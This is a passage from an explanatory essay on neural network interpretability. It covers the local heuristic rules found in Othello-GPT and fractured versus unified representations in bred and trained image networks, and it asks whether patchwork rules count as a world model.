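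The rule is a reasonable guess, because a disc played on A4 has to trap at least one opposing disc, and the discs along that row are likely targets. But the neuron that applies it also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The neuron does not apply the rule anywhere else on the board, although the rules of Othello are the same everywhere.

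The team found a similar pattern in how the network picks its moves. Othello has 1,036 local arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The team found 610 neurons that each detected, almost perfectly, a group of arrangements favouring one move, and in three layers such neurons covered about 75% of all arrangements. Switching off a single neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average, so there is only weak evidence that any one neuron matters. The team called its report interim and could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

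Othello-GPT's architecture favors local rules. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game would, because that would take about one layer per move, and it has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and many overlapping, approximate rules may be close to the best it can do. It also has plenty of room to store them. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity, its 25 million parameters can hold about 90 million bits, while a programmer could write down the rules of Othello in a few thousand.

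Later work has looked for more order inside these networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search for neurons that follow rules, so that researchers need not inspect neurons one by one. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that using a separate probe for each square ignores the distinction between squares and colours. It looks for structure that the squares share, such as a common component for "mine". A network could therefore compute the board piecemeal and still store the result in an orderly way. *MetaOthello* (2026) applies probes and edits to networks that learn several variants of the game, to study what a network shares between variants.

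### Two skulls

Kumar and colleagues regard the Othello rules as an example of a more general fault, the *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They compare such a representation to badly written software, with the same logic copied into many places. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each regularity and separate mechanisms for independent features.

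The main evidence comes from two networks with the same architecture that draw the same skull, one bred and one trained. Plotting a neuron's activity at every pixel produces a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. They found that one weight in the bred network opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. They report that every weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They chose examples that showed each network at its best while trying to keep them representative, and they published all the others.

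The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues also viewed the activity along other axes and changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might also be orderly but spread its features over many neurons, which would hide the order when looking at single neurons or weights.

The bred network is also an unusual standard for judging ordinary ones, because the sweeps measure the property that the breeding selected for. People on Picbreeder chose pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways. This favoured networks where small changes to the weights have sensible effects.

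Lehman and Stanley provide some evidence that the representation itself affects how much a network forgets. When they used an extra training term to copy the bred kind of representation into new networks, those networks forgot less during later training.

Fracture may also be avoidable without breeding. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress and reconstruct the first's activity. They penalised the first network when its activity was hard to reconstruct. Networks trained this way drew a butterfly using visibly more regular internal patterns.

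They also tested a transformer on division modulo 97, where the answers wrap around like hours on a clock. An ordinary transformer learned to solve its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the best version of the extra penalty, the typical network solved new problems after about a twelfth as many steps. The comparison does not count the work of training the second network. Still, it links regular internal patterns to success on problems that the training score does not measure.

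It is still unclear whether large language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but its answers alone do not show whether it learned one way of adding that works for everything or just enough separate ways to cover the common cases.

### Knowing what to look for

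Internal evidence can therefore distinguish between models that no test of their outputs could tell apart. But researchers can find only the kinds of representation they think to look for. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that Othello-GPT did not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

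They give another example, in which a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so this may be the most natural code for the purpose, even if it looks like an awkward way to represent distance. As with the readings of forces and ellipses in the orbit networks, a negative result is evidence only against the representation that the researcher looked for.

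The tester knows the true board in Othello, and a person can see at a glance whether a change to the skull opens its mouth. But nobody has a list of the states and regularities that a general language model should represent, so a researcher might read off a few dozen quantities correctly and still miss the ones that determine how the model behaves.

### Do local rules add up to a world model?

Even if Othello-GPT computes the board with many local rules, one can still argue that it has a world model. The board it computes is nearly always right, its predictions depend on that board, and it also works on positions that no game could reach. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* accordingly treats it as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. An Othello program with a separate instruction for every square and direction would be long, but it would correctly compute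 what follows from any move, which is what a world model is for.

One argument against counting a bag of heuristics as a world model is that captures in Othello work the same way on every square, unlike streets, which differ from one another. A network that learns captures square by square has missed this. Suppose the rules changed so that diagonal lines no longer captured anything. In a program with one general rule, a programmer would remove the four diagonals from a list of eight directions. In a bag of heuristics, every rule about a diagonal would have to change, much as the wall in the grid example invalidated 900 entries in the table of next moves. On a larger board, the general rule would still work, but the bag would contain no rules for the new squares.

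Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the definition. There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the environment's *states*, at least for the network trained on random games, which also did well on the state-tracking tests of 2024. But it seems to represent the *rules* by which states change only as a patchwork that works on the board it was trained on. Having a patchwork instead of general rules hardly matters for predicting legal moves in ordinary Othello, but it could matter a great deal for adapting to a new version of the game.

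A variant of Lehman and Stanley's method could measure how far a network treats captures as one rule. A researcher would retrain the network on positions where diagonals no longer capture, using only moves in the left half of the board, and then test its predictions in the right half. The retraining data would fit a rule change across the whole board or only on the left. If the change carried over to the right half, the network would be treating captures as one rule rather than many.
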